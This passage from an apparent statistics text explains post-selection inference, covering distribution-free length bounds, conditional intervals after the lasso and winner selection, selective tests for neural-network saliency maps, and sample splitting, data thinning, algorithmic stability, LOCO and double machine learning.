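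Suppose every customer in the gadget example has a 50% chance of buying, whatever their age and income. In a second population, age and income completely determine who buys, through an extremely irregular rule under which half of all combinations lead to a purchase. Age and income vary continuously, so in a sample from either population no two customers have the same values, and about half buy. In the second population the true probability is always 0 or 1, so a valid interval must contain the customer's actual outcome 95% of the time. The analyst cannot tell the populations apart, so the interval must also contain the outcome 95% of the time in the first. Barber proved that any interval valid for all distributions must also contain the outcome of a new case with 95% probability, as long as no single predictor value has positive probability.

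The irregular rule could just as well produce probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, or any other mixture that averages 0.5, so the interval has to make room for the values in between. If the true probability is a constant t of at most one half, and α is the permitted error, the average length of the interval is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2t}\ \text{ if } \alpha<t, \qquad \frac{t}{2\alpha}\ \text{ if } t\le\alpha<\tfrac12 .$$

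| True probability, the same for everyone | Least average length of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |

The sample size does not appear in these formulas. An interval of length 0.95 conveys almost nothing, since the interval from 0 to 1 contains every probability. The bounds are close to the best possible, because Barber constructed a valid interval whose length approaches them whenever the analyst can estimate π accurately in large samples.

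Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, extended the result to the mean of any outcome between 0 and 1, and worked out what happens when predictor values can repeat. Let M be roughly the number of different predictor values that account for most of the population. The average length of a valid interval cannot shrink faster than

$$\min\Big\{\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}},\,1\Big\},$$

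up to a factor that depends on the noise. Intervals can therefore become narrow only if M is much smaller than n². The square appears because two cases with the same predictor values reveal how much of the variation is noise, and a sample of n cases contains about n²/(2M) such pairs. With 40 yes-or-no predictors and all combinations equally likely, M is about a trillion, so n would have to be well above a million. Real data are often kinder, since most combinations hardly ever occur.

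The problem is easy if the predictors take only a few values, because the analyst can average the outcomes at each one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an interval for this case whose expected length goes to zero as the sample grows. That interval also requires an outcome with known limits. For an outcome with no limits, Lee and Barber proved that a valid 95% interval must contain any given real number at least 95% of the time, so its expected length is infinite. This happens because an enormous value can move the mean anywhere and still be too rare to appear in the sample.

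The bound improves if the analyst knows that the function is smooth, but not if the analyst knows only the distribution of the predictors. If the mean is known to change at a limited rate, the width of the intervals can shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/(2+p)}$, where $p$ is the number of predictors. With ten predictors, halving the width takes 4,096 times as much data. The analyst has to know the degree of smoothness beforehand, because an interval that is valid for rough functions cannot in general take full advantage of a function that turns out to be smooth.

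Lee and Barber also show how to build a valid interval around a network's predictions. The analyst trains any model on one part of the data, then finds predictor values that occur at least twice in the other part. At each of these values, the squared difference between the average outcome and the model's prediction, minus an estimate of the noise in that average, is an unbiased estimate of the prediction's squared error. The interval is the prediction plus or minus a margin that is computed from these estimates and is the same at every x. It has the promised coverage even if the network predicts badly, but a better network gives a narrower interval.

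Like these methods, PoSI does not restrict the shape of the mean. It can still give narrow intervals because its target is a submodel coefficient, a single weighted average of the mean responses, and many observations contribute to the estimate. The true function can take a different value at every x, and with continuous predictors the sample contains no observation at a new x.

This limit does not apply to an interval for the next outcome, because the analyst can hold back some data and count how often the intervals contain the outcomes. The analyst cannot do this for an interval meant to contain the mean response at a given x, because nobody observes that mean.

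## Intervals that condition on the selection made

PoSI intervals are valid under every selection rule. The main alternative accounts only for the rule the analyst used. It computes the interval from the distribution of the estimate over the samples in which that rule makes the same choice as it did on the observed data.

The analyst from the earlier example reports a slope only if it is significant at the 5% level. If the slope is measured in standard errors and the noise level is treated as known, the estimate follows a normal curve around the true slope θ over all samples. Over the reported samples, it follows the same curve with the part between −1.96 and 1.96 removed and the rest scaled up to a total probability of one. This truncated normal distribution has only one unknown, θ, so the analyst can form a 95% interval from every value of θ for which the observed estimate lies between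 the distribution's 2.5% and 97.5% points.

| Estimate | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.14 to 4.06 | −0.69 to 3.36 |
| 3.0 | 1.04 to 4.96 | −0.02 to 4.94 |
| 5.0 | 3.04 to 6.96 | 2.97 to 6.96 |

If the true slope is zero, the conditional intervals contain it in 95% of the reported samples, whereas the ordinary intervals never do. An estimate has to be about 3.02 standard errors from zero before its conditional interval excludes zero. The correction is very small for estimates far beyond the threshold, such as five standard errors, because a slope that large would almost always be reported.

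### The lasso as a set of inequalities

The lasso weighs all the predictors at once, but Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) found in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* that its selection can also be expressed as thresholds. Like Berk and colleagues, they assume fixed predictors and normal noise with equal variance, put no restriction on the mean responses μ, and target the submodel coefficients. They treat the noise level as known, but in practice estimate it from the full model when there are enough observations.

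The lasso minimises

$$\tfrac12\|Y-Xb\|^2+\lambda\|b\|_1 ,$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose it selects the submodel M, and let s list the signs (plus or minus) of the selected coefficients. Two conditions must then hold:

- The lasso coefficients for M equal $(X_M^TX_M)^{-1}(X_M^TY-\lambda s)$, and each must have the sign that s gives it.
- For every predictor outside M, the inner product with the lasso's residuals must be smaller than λ in absolute value. Otherwise the predictor would have entered.

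For a given M and s, both conditions are linear in the responses. They can therefore be written together as

$$\{\hat M=M,\ \hat s=s\}=\{Y: AY\le b\},$$

where A and b depend on the predictors, λ, M and s. If the lasso picks five of the 13 Boston predictors, there are five inequalities for the signs and 16 for the eight omitted predictors. The inequalities carve out a region with flat faces, a polyhedron, which gives the polyhedral method its name.

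The next step reduces this region to limits on a single number. The responses split into a part along the adjusted predictor and a remainder z:

$$Y=\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}\,\tilde x_{j\cdot M}+z .$$

For normal noise, z is independent of $\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}$. Hold z fixed and let the estimate vary, so that Y moves along a line. Each inequality $a_i^TY\le b_i$ then sets either an upper or a lower limit on the estimate. The tightest limits are

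$$V^-=\max_{i:\,a_i^T\tilde x_{j\cdot M}<0}\frac{b_i-a_i^Tz}{a_i^T\tilde x_{j\cdot M}},\qquad V^+=\min_{i:\,a_i^T\tilde x_{j\cdot M}>0}\frac{b_i-a_i^Tz}{a_i^T\tilde x_{j\cdot M}} .$$

Since they depend only on z, they behave like constants. Given the selection and z, the estimate is normal with mean $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ and variance $\sigma^2/\|\tilde x_{j\cdot M}\|^2$, truncated to the stretch from $V^-$ to $V^+$. Write $F_\theta$ for the cumulative distribution of this truncated normal when the target is θ. The interval runs from L to U, where

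$$F_L(\hat\beta_{j\cdot M})=0.975,\qquad F_U(\hat\beta_{j\cdot M})=0.025 .$$

$F_\theta$ decreases as θ increases, so each equation has exactly one solution. The interval covers its target in exactly 95% of the samples with a given z, and therefore in 95% of all samples in which the lasso selects M with those signs.

These intervals are possible even though, by Leeb and Pötscher's theorem, nobody can reliably estimate the distribution of an estimate after selection. Holding z fixed leaves the target as the only unknown, so the analyst can try out values of the target instead of estimating the distribution.

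Conditioning on the signs as well as the submodel is optional, and it can make the interval much wider. In the threshold example, an analyst who conditions on the estimate being positive as well as significant gets an interval from −24.3 to 3.36 for an estimate of 2.1, instead of −0.69 to 3.36. To condition on the submodel alone, the analyst computes the limits for every pattern of signs and truncates the normal curve to the union of the resulting ranges. The number of patterns doubles with each selected predictor, from 32 with five predictors to more than a million with 20. Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between the two versions when the effects were strong, but fixing the signs gave very wide intervals when the effects were weak.

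In a test of the method on a standard data set about diabetes patients, the lasso kept four predictors: body mass index, blood pressure and two blood measurements called S3 and S5. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were nearly the same as the ordinary ones, while the PoSI intervals were 1.36 times as wide. S3 was significant by its ordinary interval but not by its conditional or PoSI interval.

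The argument works for any selection rule that linear inequalities can describe. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*, applied it to forward stepwise regression and to least angle regression, a relative of the lasso that adds predictors gradually. They also released the R package selectiveInference, which computes the p-values and intervals.

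### The winner and the runner-up

If the analyst reports the largest of many independent estimates, the selection rule requires only that the largest estimate exceed the second largest. Neufeld and colleagues therefore hold the second-largest estimate fixed, and the largest then follows a normal distribution truncated from below at that value. The lower limit $V^-$ is the second-largest estimate, and there is no upper limit.

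The table gives 95% intervals for a winner whose estimate is 4.0 standard errors. The ordinary interval runs from 2.04 to 5.96 in every row.

| Runner-up's estimate | Conditional interval for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.96 to 5.96 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 to 5.93 |
| 3.5 | −3.49 to 5.81 |
| 3.9 | −32.9 to 5.05 |

With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni interval runs from 0.52 to 7.48 regardless of the runner-up's result. The conditional interval is shorter than the Bonferroni interval in the first two rows and much longer in the last two.

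The lower end is as low as −32.9 because the calculation takes it as given that the estimate exceeded 3.9, however improbable that was. A candidate with a true effect of −32.9 would almost never produce an estimate of 4.0. But if a normal variable with that mean does exceed 3.9, it nearly always does so only slightly, and by 0.1 or more 2.5% of the time. We therefore cannot rule out that mean.

### What each guarantee is worth

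The conditional interval achieves conditional coverage:

$$P\big(\beta_{j\cdot M}\text{ lies in its interval}\mid\hat M=M\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every submodel } M .$$

Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, but the reverse is not true. Neufeld and colleagues showed this with nominal 90% intervals in the simulation described earlier, in which the best candidate's true effect was four standard errors. When a wrong candidate won, the ordinary interval never covered its target.

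| Samples counted | Bonferroni | Conditional, by construction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.983 | 0.90 |
| The best candidate won | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| A wrong candidate won | 0.811 | 0.90 |

Bonferroni intervals have more than 90% coverage overall because they almost always cover when the right candidate is selected, but when a wrong one is selected, they miss about 20% of the time.

Suppose a government tests several job-training programmes in a trial and adopts the one with the largest estimated effect. Bonferroni intervals understate the uncertainty exactly when the government has adopted the wrong programme. Neufeld and colleagues write that "when we are wrong", "we are wrong twice", and conclude that conditional coverage should be the goal. Conditional coverage also leads directly to a valid significance test for whatever the analyst selected.

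Lee and colleagues add that if every interval in a regression table has 95% conditional coverage, then the share of reported intervals that miss their targets averages at most 5% among the samples in which the analyst selects anything. This is weaker than PoSI's guarantee that all the intervals in a table are correct together in 95% of samples. With ten selected predictors, a table of conditional intervals contains at least one miss in about 40% of samples if the misses are independent, and in at most 50% whether or not they are. So neither method's guarantee implies the other's.

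The case for the weaker, unconditional goal is mostly practical. Neufeld and colleagues accept that conditional coverage can be so strict that it leaves almost no power to detect anything. In the last row of the runner-up table, for example, two estimates near 4.0 out of 100 are good evidence that both candidates have real effects. The Bonferroni interval reflects that evidence, but the conditional interval is useless. Someone who judges a method by its record over many decisions, most of them about the right candidate, may reasonably prefer Bonferroni. The conditional guarantee is more relevant to a reader who has one reported result and wants to know how far to trust it.

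The stronger objection to conditioning is that the analyst has to know the selection rule exactly. PoSI works for rules that nobody wrote down, but an analyst cannot condition on an impression of a residual plot. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that each new selection method needs its own theory, and that the existing theory does not cover transformations of the variables or choices made from graphs. Even for the lasso, Lee and colleagues derived their intervals for a λ that does not depend on the responses, but most analysts choose λ by cross-validation, which uses the responses.

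### Intervals of infinite expected length

In the winner example the interval grows without limit as the runner-up gets closer, which makes its expected length infinite. Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb proved in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that the expected length is infinite for every value of the target whenever selection truncates the estimate to a range with an upper or a lower end.

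The conditional interval has infinite expected length because the estimate falls close to the limit too often. When the estimate is a small distance of d standard errors from the limit, a 95% interval is about 3.66/d standard errors long. The probability of landing within d of the limit is proportional to d, so an interval ten times as long is only about ten times as rare, which makes the expected length infinite. For example, if the winner's true effect equals the runner-up's estimate, the conditional interval is longer than about 60 standard errors in 5% of samples and longer than about 290 in 1%. The ordinary interval is always 3.92 standard errors long.

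If the allowed set extends to infinity in both directions, the length has a limit. The threshold example is of this kind, since both large positive and large negative estimates lead to a report. For the lasso, Kivaranovic and Leeb proved the following:

- Conditional on the submodel and the signs, the expected length is infinite for every nonempty submodel.
- Conditional on the submodel alone, it is always finite when the lasso selects a single predictor and typically finite when it selects all of them. In between, it depends on the predictor values and on the submodel, but not on the true slopes.

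In simulations with 100 observations and various numbers of predictors and penalties, the infinite case was the usual one, except when the penalty was so large that the lasso dropped almost all the predictors or so small that it kept almost all of them.

Intervals can have infinite average length and still be short in most samples, so the theorem alone is not a reason to reject the method. But long intervals do occur in practice. Kuchibhotla and colleagues applied conditional inference to the Boston data, once after forward stepwise regression and once after the lasso. The size of the slopes suggests that they are for the logarithm of house values.

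| Predictor | After forward stepwise | After the lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lower-status residents | −0.052 to 0.053 | −0.041 to −0.034 |
| Crime rate | −0.034 to 0.026 | −0.012 to −0.007 |
| Pupils per teacher | −0.045 to 0.043 | −0.051 to −0.031 |
| Share of African-American residents | −∞ to 0.007 | 0.0002 to 0.0006 |
| Borders the river | 0.164 to ∞ | not selected |

Two of the 13 stepwise intervals have an infinite end. On the same data, the interval for the first predictor in the table is 16 times as wide after stepwise regression as after the lasso. Stepwise regression kept all 13 predictors, so it selected the full model, and ordinary intervals would have been valid for an analyst who had planned to fit that model. Much of the extra width probably comes from conditioning on the order in which the predictors entered, which the method does to keep the inequalities manageable.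 The lasso intervals also have a problem, because Kuchibhotla and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation.

### Randomised selection and hybrid intervals

Long intervals arise because selection has a sharp cutoff, which the analyst can smooth by adding random noise to the data. The analyst selects the model from the noisy data, then computes the interval from the original data, conditional on that selection. An estimate slightly below the old cutoff could now have led to the same selection, so an estimate near the cutoff is no longer evidence for extreme values of the target. Kuchibhotla and colleagues cite a later proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the expected length is then bounded. Selecting the model on only part of the observations, known as data carving, also works.

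The added noise can make the selection rule choose a slightly worse model. Neufeld and colleagues note that a very small amount of noise shortens the intervals drastically. In their simulations with regression trees, conditioning without added noise found the true groups most accurately but often gave very wide intervals when the signal was weak. The analyst still has to derive a new conditional distribution for each selection rule.

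The other repair, the hybrid interval of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, combines the two guarantees. It starts from a simultaneous interval at a very high confidence level, then conditions on both the selection and the target lying inside that interval. Suppose the analyst allots a tenth of the 5% error to the simultaneous interval. If the winner among 100 candidates has an estimate of 4.0, the 99.5% Bonferroni interval runs from −0.06 to 8.06. The hybrid interval cannot extend beyond it, so its lower end is at worst −0.06, whereas the purely conditional interval reached −32.9. When the runner-up is far behind, the hybrid interval stays close to the ordinary one. Its unconditional coverage is at least 95%, but its conditional guarantee holds only over samples in which the simultaneous interval contains the target.

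### How the methods compared in 2020

Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2020) compared the software then available in settings typical of medical studies, in *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*. They simulated 747 scenarios with 900 data sets each. Some scenarios had four normally distributed predictors, and the others had 17 predictors with skewed and yes-or-no variables like those in real studies. All the intervals had a nominal level of 90%.

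Conditional intervals after a lasso tuned by cross-validation came close to that level. Their median coverage across scenarios was 2.5 percentage points too low with four predictors and less than one point too low with 17. After the adaptive lasso, which penalises weak predictors more heavily, it was six points too low with four predictors. PoSI intervals were conservative, especially with 17 predictors. With four, however, their coverage became unreliable for predictors that the lasso rarely selected. This is to be expected, because the PoSI guarantee does not condition on which model was selected.

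The conditional intervals were also unstable. With 17 predictors and a cross-validated lasso, about 26% of runs gave at least one interval that was infinite or did not contain its own estimate. The theory itself can produce intervals that exclude their own estimates. For instance, if the winner exceeds the runner-up by only 0.0125 standard errors, the whole conditional interval lies at least about 1.6 standard errors below the winner's estimate. A single weak predictor in the selected model could make the intervals for all the others extremely wide. When the analyst set λ without using the responses, fewer than 4% of runs were unstable.

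Kammer and colleagues concluded that the methods were useful to experienced statisticians but that the software was neither user-friendly nor robust. Their study covers conditioning without added noise, so it provides little evidence about the randomised versions.

### Testing what a trained network highlights

Conditioning requires only that the analyst can determine which data would have led to the same selection, and this is possible for some neural networks. Ichiro Takeuchi's group at Nagoya University has used conditioning to test the regions that networks pick out of their inputs, such as the part of a brain scan that a network marks as abnormal.

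*si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package for such tests. The network is already trained and stays fixed. The data are the n pixel values of one new image, $X=s+\varepsilon$, where s is the true signal and ε is normal noise whose covariance must be known or estimated from separate data. The network gives each pixel a score and highlights the pixels that score above a threshold τ. The null hypothesis is that the average true signal is the same in the highlighted region as in the rest of the image. An ordinary test is invalid because the network tends to highlight places where the noise is unusual.

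There are too many possible regions for a simultaneous correction. A 16 × 16 image has $2^{256}$ sets of pixels, and the Bonferroni p-value in the package's worked example is 1.0.

The conditional calculation follows the one for the lasso. Let t be the observed difference between the two averages. The rest of the information in the image stays fixed, so the image can be written as a + bt and moves along a line as t changes. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Along the line, the input to each unit is a linear function of t until some unit's input crosses zero. Between two such crossings the whole network is therefore linear in t, and so is each pixel's score. The program proceeds as follows:

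1. Start at one end of a long stretch of the line and find the segment on which no unit switches and no pixel's score crosses τ.
2. Record the segment if the network highlights the same region there as in the observed image.
3. Step just past the end of the segment and repeat.

Under the null hypothesis, t follows a normal distribution with mean zero, truncated to the recorded segments. The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives a value further from zero than the observed one.

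In the package's example, a network highlights part of a 16 × 16 image that contains only noise. The ordinary p-value is 0.09 and the conditional one is 0.43. Katsuoka and colleagues ran the test on 500 pure-noise images for each of three networks, one that detects anomalies, one that outlines objects and one that classifies images. The conditional p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be, so a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. The ordinary p-values were not evenly spread, and their false-alarm rate exceeded the nominal level. The researchers showed this in plots of the p-values rather than as a measured rate, and 500 images would estimate a 5% rate only to within about two percentage points. When they added a signal of three noise standard deviations to a square patch, the conditional test had high power and the Bonferroni test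 had little.

*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) does the same for networks that analyse recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The network marks the sensors and moments that contributed most to its classification, and the test compares their average voltage with the average for those that contributed least. Here too the noise is normal with a known covariance, and the true signal can be anything.

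These assumptions are easier to meet in simulations than with hospital scans, whose noise may be neither normal nor well understood. The network must also consist of linear and piecewise-linear operations, and computing time increases with the network's size.

These tests concern the input data. A small p-value is evidence that the true signal in the highlighted part of this image differs from that in the rest. It does not show that the network's classification is right, and the method gives no confidence intervals for the network's weights, which may not have unique true values to cover. The network serves only as a selection rule, like the lasso, and the target is an ordinary difference of averages. The method takes the trained network as given. Inference from the training data would require describing every training set that leads to the same network, which nobody can do for the long,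 random search that training involves.

Conditioning can handle a search if each step compares quantities that are linear in the responses. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (*Post-ADC Inference*, 2026) apply it to automated searches for good settings, such as tuning a machine-learning model, where each result determines which setting to try next. They condition on the whole path of the search as well as on the final selection, and obtain p-values and confidence intervals. The target can be, for example, the average true performance of the best few settings found. The intervals are exact for any sample size and require no assumption about how performance depends on the settings, but the noise must be normal with a variance that is known or estimated from separate data.

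## Using separate data for choosing and for inference

An analyst who conditions on a selection has to work out which data would have led to it. Sample splitting avoids that step. The analyst randomly divides the observations into two halves before looking at them, chooses a model using one half, and computes ordinary confidence intervals from the other.

Let $\hat q$ be the analyst's choice and $\theta_q$ the target that goes with choice q. If the observations are independent, the selection half carries no information about the noise in the inference half, so

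$$P\big(\theta_{\hat q}\text{ lies in its interval}\mid \hat q=q\big)=P\big(\theta_q\text{ lies in its interval}\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Given the selection half of the data, the target is fixed, as if it had been chosen in advance. This argument holds for each possible choice separately, so splitting gives coverage conditional on the choice as well as on average.

The argument does not depend on how the analyst chose the model. In the selection half, the analyst can log-transform a variable after looking at a residual plot, which PoSI does not cover, or train a neural network, as long as the procedure is fixed before anyone looks at the inference half. Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, proved that the coverage holds in large samples uniformly over selection rules that keep at most a preset number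 of predictors, without assuming that the true relationship is linear. They knew of only two approaches with this kind of guarantee, splitting and simultaneous inference. They quote G. A. Barnard, who in 1974 called sample splitting "one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics".

### What an even split costs

Intervals computed from half the data are about √2 times as wide as those from the full sample. In full-sample standard errors, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.77, still well below the PoSI constant K of 3.59 for the Boston data. But PoSI covers all the slopes in the selected model at once. To do the same for a model with five predictors, data splitting needs a Bonferroni correction, which raises the multiplier to 3.64. PoSI intervals are narrower when K is small, as with two predictors.

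Splitting the data also makes the choice of model less reliable. If a predictor's true slope is three standard errors from zero in the full sample, the predictor would pass a 5% significance test on that sample about 85% of the time. On half the data, the slope is only 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the predictor would pass about 56% of the time.

The target also depends on the split, because a different random half can lead to a different submodel. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that this randomness differs from the bootstrap's, which shrinks as the number of resamples grows. An analyst who dislikes the result of one split and draws another is selecting again, so it is best to fix the split in advance. If a slope in the selected model contradicts what is known about the subject, the analyst also can't revise the model and still get valid intervals from the inference half, because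 that half has already been used.

Splitting can leave no information about the target. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, regression trees fitted to the selection observations sometimes produced a group with no inference observations, so the interval for that group's mean was infinite.

The largest restriction is that the two halves of the data must be independent. The same local shocks may affect house values in neighbouring tracts, and a random split puts neighbours in different halves. Suppose the errors of an estimate in the two halves have a correlation of 0.5, and the analyst picks a candidate with no true effect because its error in the selection half is 2.7 standard errors. Its error in the inference half then averages 1.35 standard errors, and the ordinary 95% interval covers zero only about 76% of the time. If the dependence stays within known clusters, such as towns or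 patients, the analyst can assign each cluster entirely to one half. Kuchibhotla and colleagues cite an extension to weakly dependent data, but consider the subject too immature for general use.

### Carving, thinning and fission

Splitting discards any information about the target that remains in the selection half after the choice. Data carving recovers this information by selecting on one part of the data and then computing the interval from all the data, conditional on the choice that part produced. If the choice was obvious, the interval is nearly as narrow as an ordinary one from the full sample. Like the other conditional methods, carving needs a new distribution for each selection rule.

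Data thinning divides each observation instead of the sample. Let Y be normal with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The analyst picks a fraction ε, draws independent noise ζ, and forms two parts:

$$Y^{\text{sel}}=\varepsilon Y+\zeta,\qquad Y^{\text{inf}}=(1-\varepsilon)Y-\zeta,\qquad \zeta\sim N\big(0,\ \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2\big).$$

Their covariance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2=0$, so they are independent because they are jointly normal. The fraction ε is the share of the information used for selection.

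Thinning can solve the winner problem, but splitting cannot because there is only one estimate per candidate. For example, two candidates might have estimates of 4.0 and 3.9, with a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0.5, so that ζ has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Noise drawn | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Part for selection | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Part for inference | 1.70 | 2.15 |

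Candidate A wins. The inference part of its data estimates half its mean, so the analyst doubles the estimate to 3.4, with a standard error of 1.41. The 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 6.17, whereas the conditional interval for the same winner and runner-up began at −32.9. The thinned interval has the same width however close the two candidates are. In return, the analyst has to accept B as the winner if the noise puts B ahead.

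Unlike splitting, the method requires the correct variance. If the true variance is 1 and the analyst uses 0.5, the two parts have a correlation of one third, and some of the selection error carries over into the interval.

Thinning also works for other distributions, including the Poisson, for which the analyst assigns each counted event to one part or the other by a coin toss. Thinning is impossible for yes-or-no outcomes. Data fission covers some cases where thinning is impossible by allowing the two parts to be dependent, provided that the distribution of one given the other is known. For example, an analyst could copy each customer's purchase decision and flip the copy with probability 0.2. If the copy shows a purchase, the odds that the customer really bought are four times the original odds. The analyst selects a model from the copies and allows for this known factor when analysing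 the real outcomes. The noise-splitting that Lei and colleagues used for growth curves is also called fission, but its two parts are independent, so here it counts as thinning.

### Score thinning

Perry, Panigrahi and Witten (2026), in *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning*, extended thinning to the lasso and similar methods without assuming normal outcomes. The analyst estimates the variance of each outcome, draws normal noise $W_i$ with that variance, and makes two noisy data sets:

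$$Y_i+\gamma W_i\ \text{ for selection},\qquad Y_i-\tfrac1\gamma W_i\ \text{ for inference}.$$

The analyst runs the lasso on the first dataset, then fits the selected submodel to the second with standard software and computes the usual interval with a sandwich standard error. With γ = 1, the interval for a linear regression slope is √2 times as wide as the ordinary one, the same as with an even split of the data. With γ = 2, it is only 1.12 times as wide, but selection is much noisier.

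The individual outcomes do not have to be normal because choosing the submodel and computing the interval both depend on the data almost entirely through the score, the gradient of the fitting criterion. The score is a sum over all observations, so it is approximately normal in large samples. Splitting its noise makes the choice of submodel nearly independent of whether the interval covers its target. Perry and colleagues proved that conditional coverage then reaches the nominal level as the sample grows. The observations must be independent but need not be identically distributed. The method applies to logistic regression, for which exact thinning is impossible.

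In simulations with 40 correlated predictors, ten of which had real effects, intervals from score thinning achieved their nominal 90% coverage. They were narrower than those from sample splitting but wider than those from conditional methods designed for the randomised lasso. The proof keeps the number of predictors fixed and assumes slopes small enough that the choice of submodel remains uncertain in large samples. It covers penalties such as the lasso's but does not cover neural network training.

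### Stable selection

Splitting and PoSI protect against every selection rule, including rules that search for patterns in noise. A rule whose choice depends little on the data should need less protection. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, formalized this using ideas from differential privacy, a theory of how to release statistics without revealing any one person's data.

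A selection rule is η-stable if, for nearly all samples, it makes each choice with probability at most $e^{\eta}$ times that choice's probability under a random guess made without seeing the sample. The guess can depend on the rule and the population. Because it is independent of the data, an ordinary interval for the guessed target misses no more often than it should. Using the real choice instead multiplies the probability of a miss by at most $e^{\eta}$, so ordinary intervals with permitted error $\alpha e^{-\eta}$ miss with probability at most α, apart from a small allowance for unusual samples.

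| η | Permitted error for 95% coverage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.36 |
| 2 | 0.68% | 2.71 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 3.02 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.59 |

For a single slope in the Boston data, a rule with η below 5 would need a smaller multiplier than PoSI. The theorem does not require independent observations, so it can apply where data splitting fails.

Few selection rules are stable without modification, because a tiny change in the data can reverse a close choice. Zrnic and Jordan therefore add random noise to the rule's comparisons, which can make the choice worse. For the largest of 100 independent estimates, with η = 1 and half of the 5% error set aside for unusual samples, their method adds noise with a standard deviation of about ten standard errors, and the interval multiplier is 2.60. Thinning gives equally wide intervals with noise of only about 1.1 standard errors,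 if the variance is known. Bonferroni needs no noise but has a multiplier of 3.48. The heavy noise does little harm when one candidate is far ahead. In a simulation with 50 observations and 50 to 200 predictors, the stable rule chose better predictors than data splitting did at the same interval width.

An analyst needs a proven value of η to use the theorem. Proving one is feasible for a lasso with added noise, but not when a person chooses the model by looking at plots.

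### Measuring what a predictor adds to a network

After training a network on one part of the data, the analyst can treat it as fixed when using the other part for inference. Its weights still have no unique true values, so the analyst needs a target that depends only on the network's predictions.

Leave-one-covariate-out inference, or LOCO, measures how much worse the predictions become without a given predictor. The analyst trains one network $\hat f$ on the selection half with all the predictors, and another, $\hat f_{-j}$, on the same half without predictor j. For each observation in the inference half, the analyst computes

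$$\Delta_i=|Y_i-\hat f_{-j}(X_i)|-|Y_i-\hat f(X_i)| .$$

Both networks are already fixed, so the $\Delta_i$ are independent draws from one distribution, and the ordinary confidence interval for a mean covers the target, which is the mean of that distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving out nitrogen oxide increases the error in predicted house values by an average of $400 across 253 Boston tracts, with a standard deviation of $2,000. The standard error is $126, and the interval runs from about $150 to $650.

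Rinaldo and colleagues developed the theory for linear fits but define the target for any fitted model. They argue that this target is easier to interpret than a slope when no linear model is correct, and that it can be estimated more accurately. For k selected predictors, the width of their LOCO intervals grows only with the logarithm of k, compared with a power of k for slopes after splitting. The method requires independent observations from one population and at most a mild condition on extreme outcomes. A version that uses the median of the $\Delta_i$ requires even weaker assumptions.

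The number describes these two trained networks, not the predictor's role in the world. If two predictors nearly duplicate each other, removing either one barely changes accuracy, even if together they matter a great deal. Two networks trained from different random starting points also differ a little in accuracy, so a useless predictor can have a target slightly above or below zero. A narrow interval that excludes zero by a few dollars may reflect only that difference. The analyst also has to train an extra network for each predictor tested, using only half the data each time. Rinaldo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accurate inference and accurate prediction.

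### One effect, with a network for the controls

Many analysts want the effect of one variable D, such as air pollution, and need the other variables X only as controls. Double machine learning, also called debiased machine learning, lets a network handle the controls. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out the general theory in 2018. In its simplest form the model is

$$Y=\theta D+g(X)+\varepsilon,\qquad D=m(X)+V,$$

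where θ is the target, V is the part of D that the controls do not predict, and g and m can be complicated functions. One could train a network for g, subtract its predictions from Y and regress the rest on D. But any error in the network then carries over to the estimate of θ in proportion.

The remedy is to remove the controls from both sides. One network predicts Y from X, with true function ℓ, and another predicts D from X. The estimate is the slope from regressing one set of residuals on the other:

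$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \big(D_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)\big(Y_i-\hat\ell(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(D_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)^2}.$$

It has the same form as the formula for a least-squares slope, with the network's residual for D in place of the adjusted predictor. The estimate solves an equation that sets the average of the following expression, the orthogonal score, to zero:

$$\big(Y-\ell(X)-\theta(D-m(X))\big)\big(D-m(X)\big).$$

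"Orthogonal" means that small errors in ℓ or m do not change its average to first order. What remains in the estimate is a bias of

$$\frac{E[(m-\hat m)(\ell-\hat\ell)]-\theta\,E[(m-\hat m)^2]}{E[V^2]+E[(m-\hat m)^2]},$$

in which every error appears multiplied by another error. Suppose there are 10,000 observations, V and ε have a standard deviation of 1, and each network is typically off by 0.05. The bias is then around 0.0025 for a moderate θ, and the standard error is 0.01. The one-sided approach could be off by as much as 0.05, or five standard errors.

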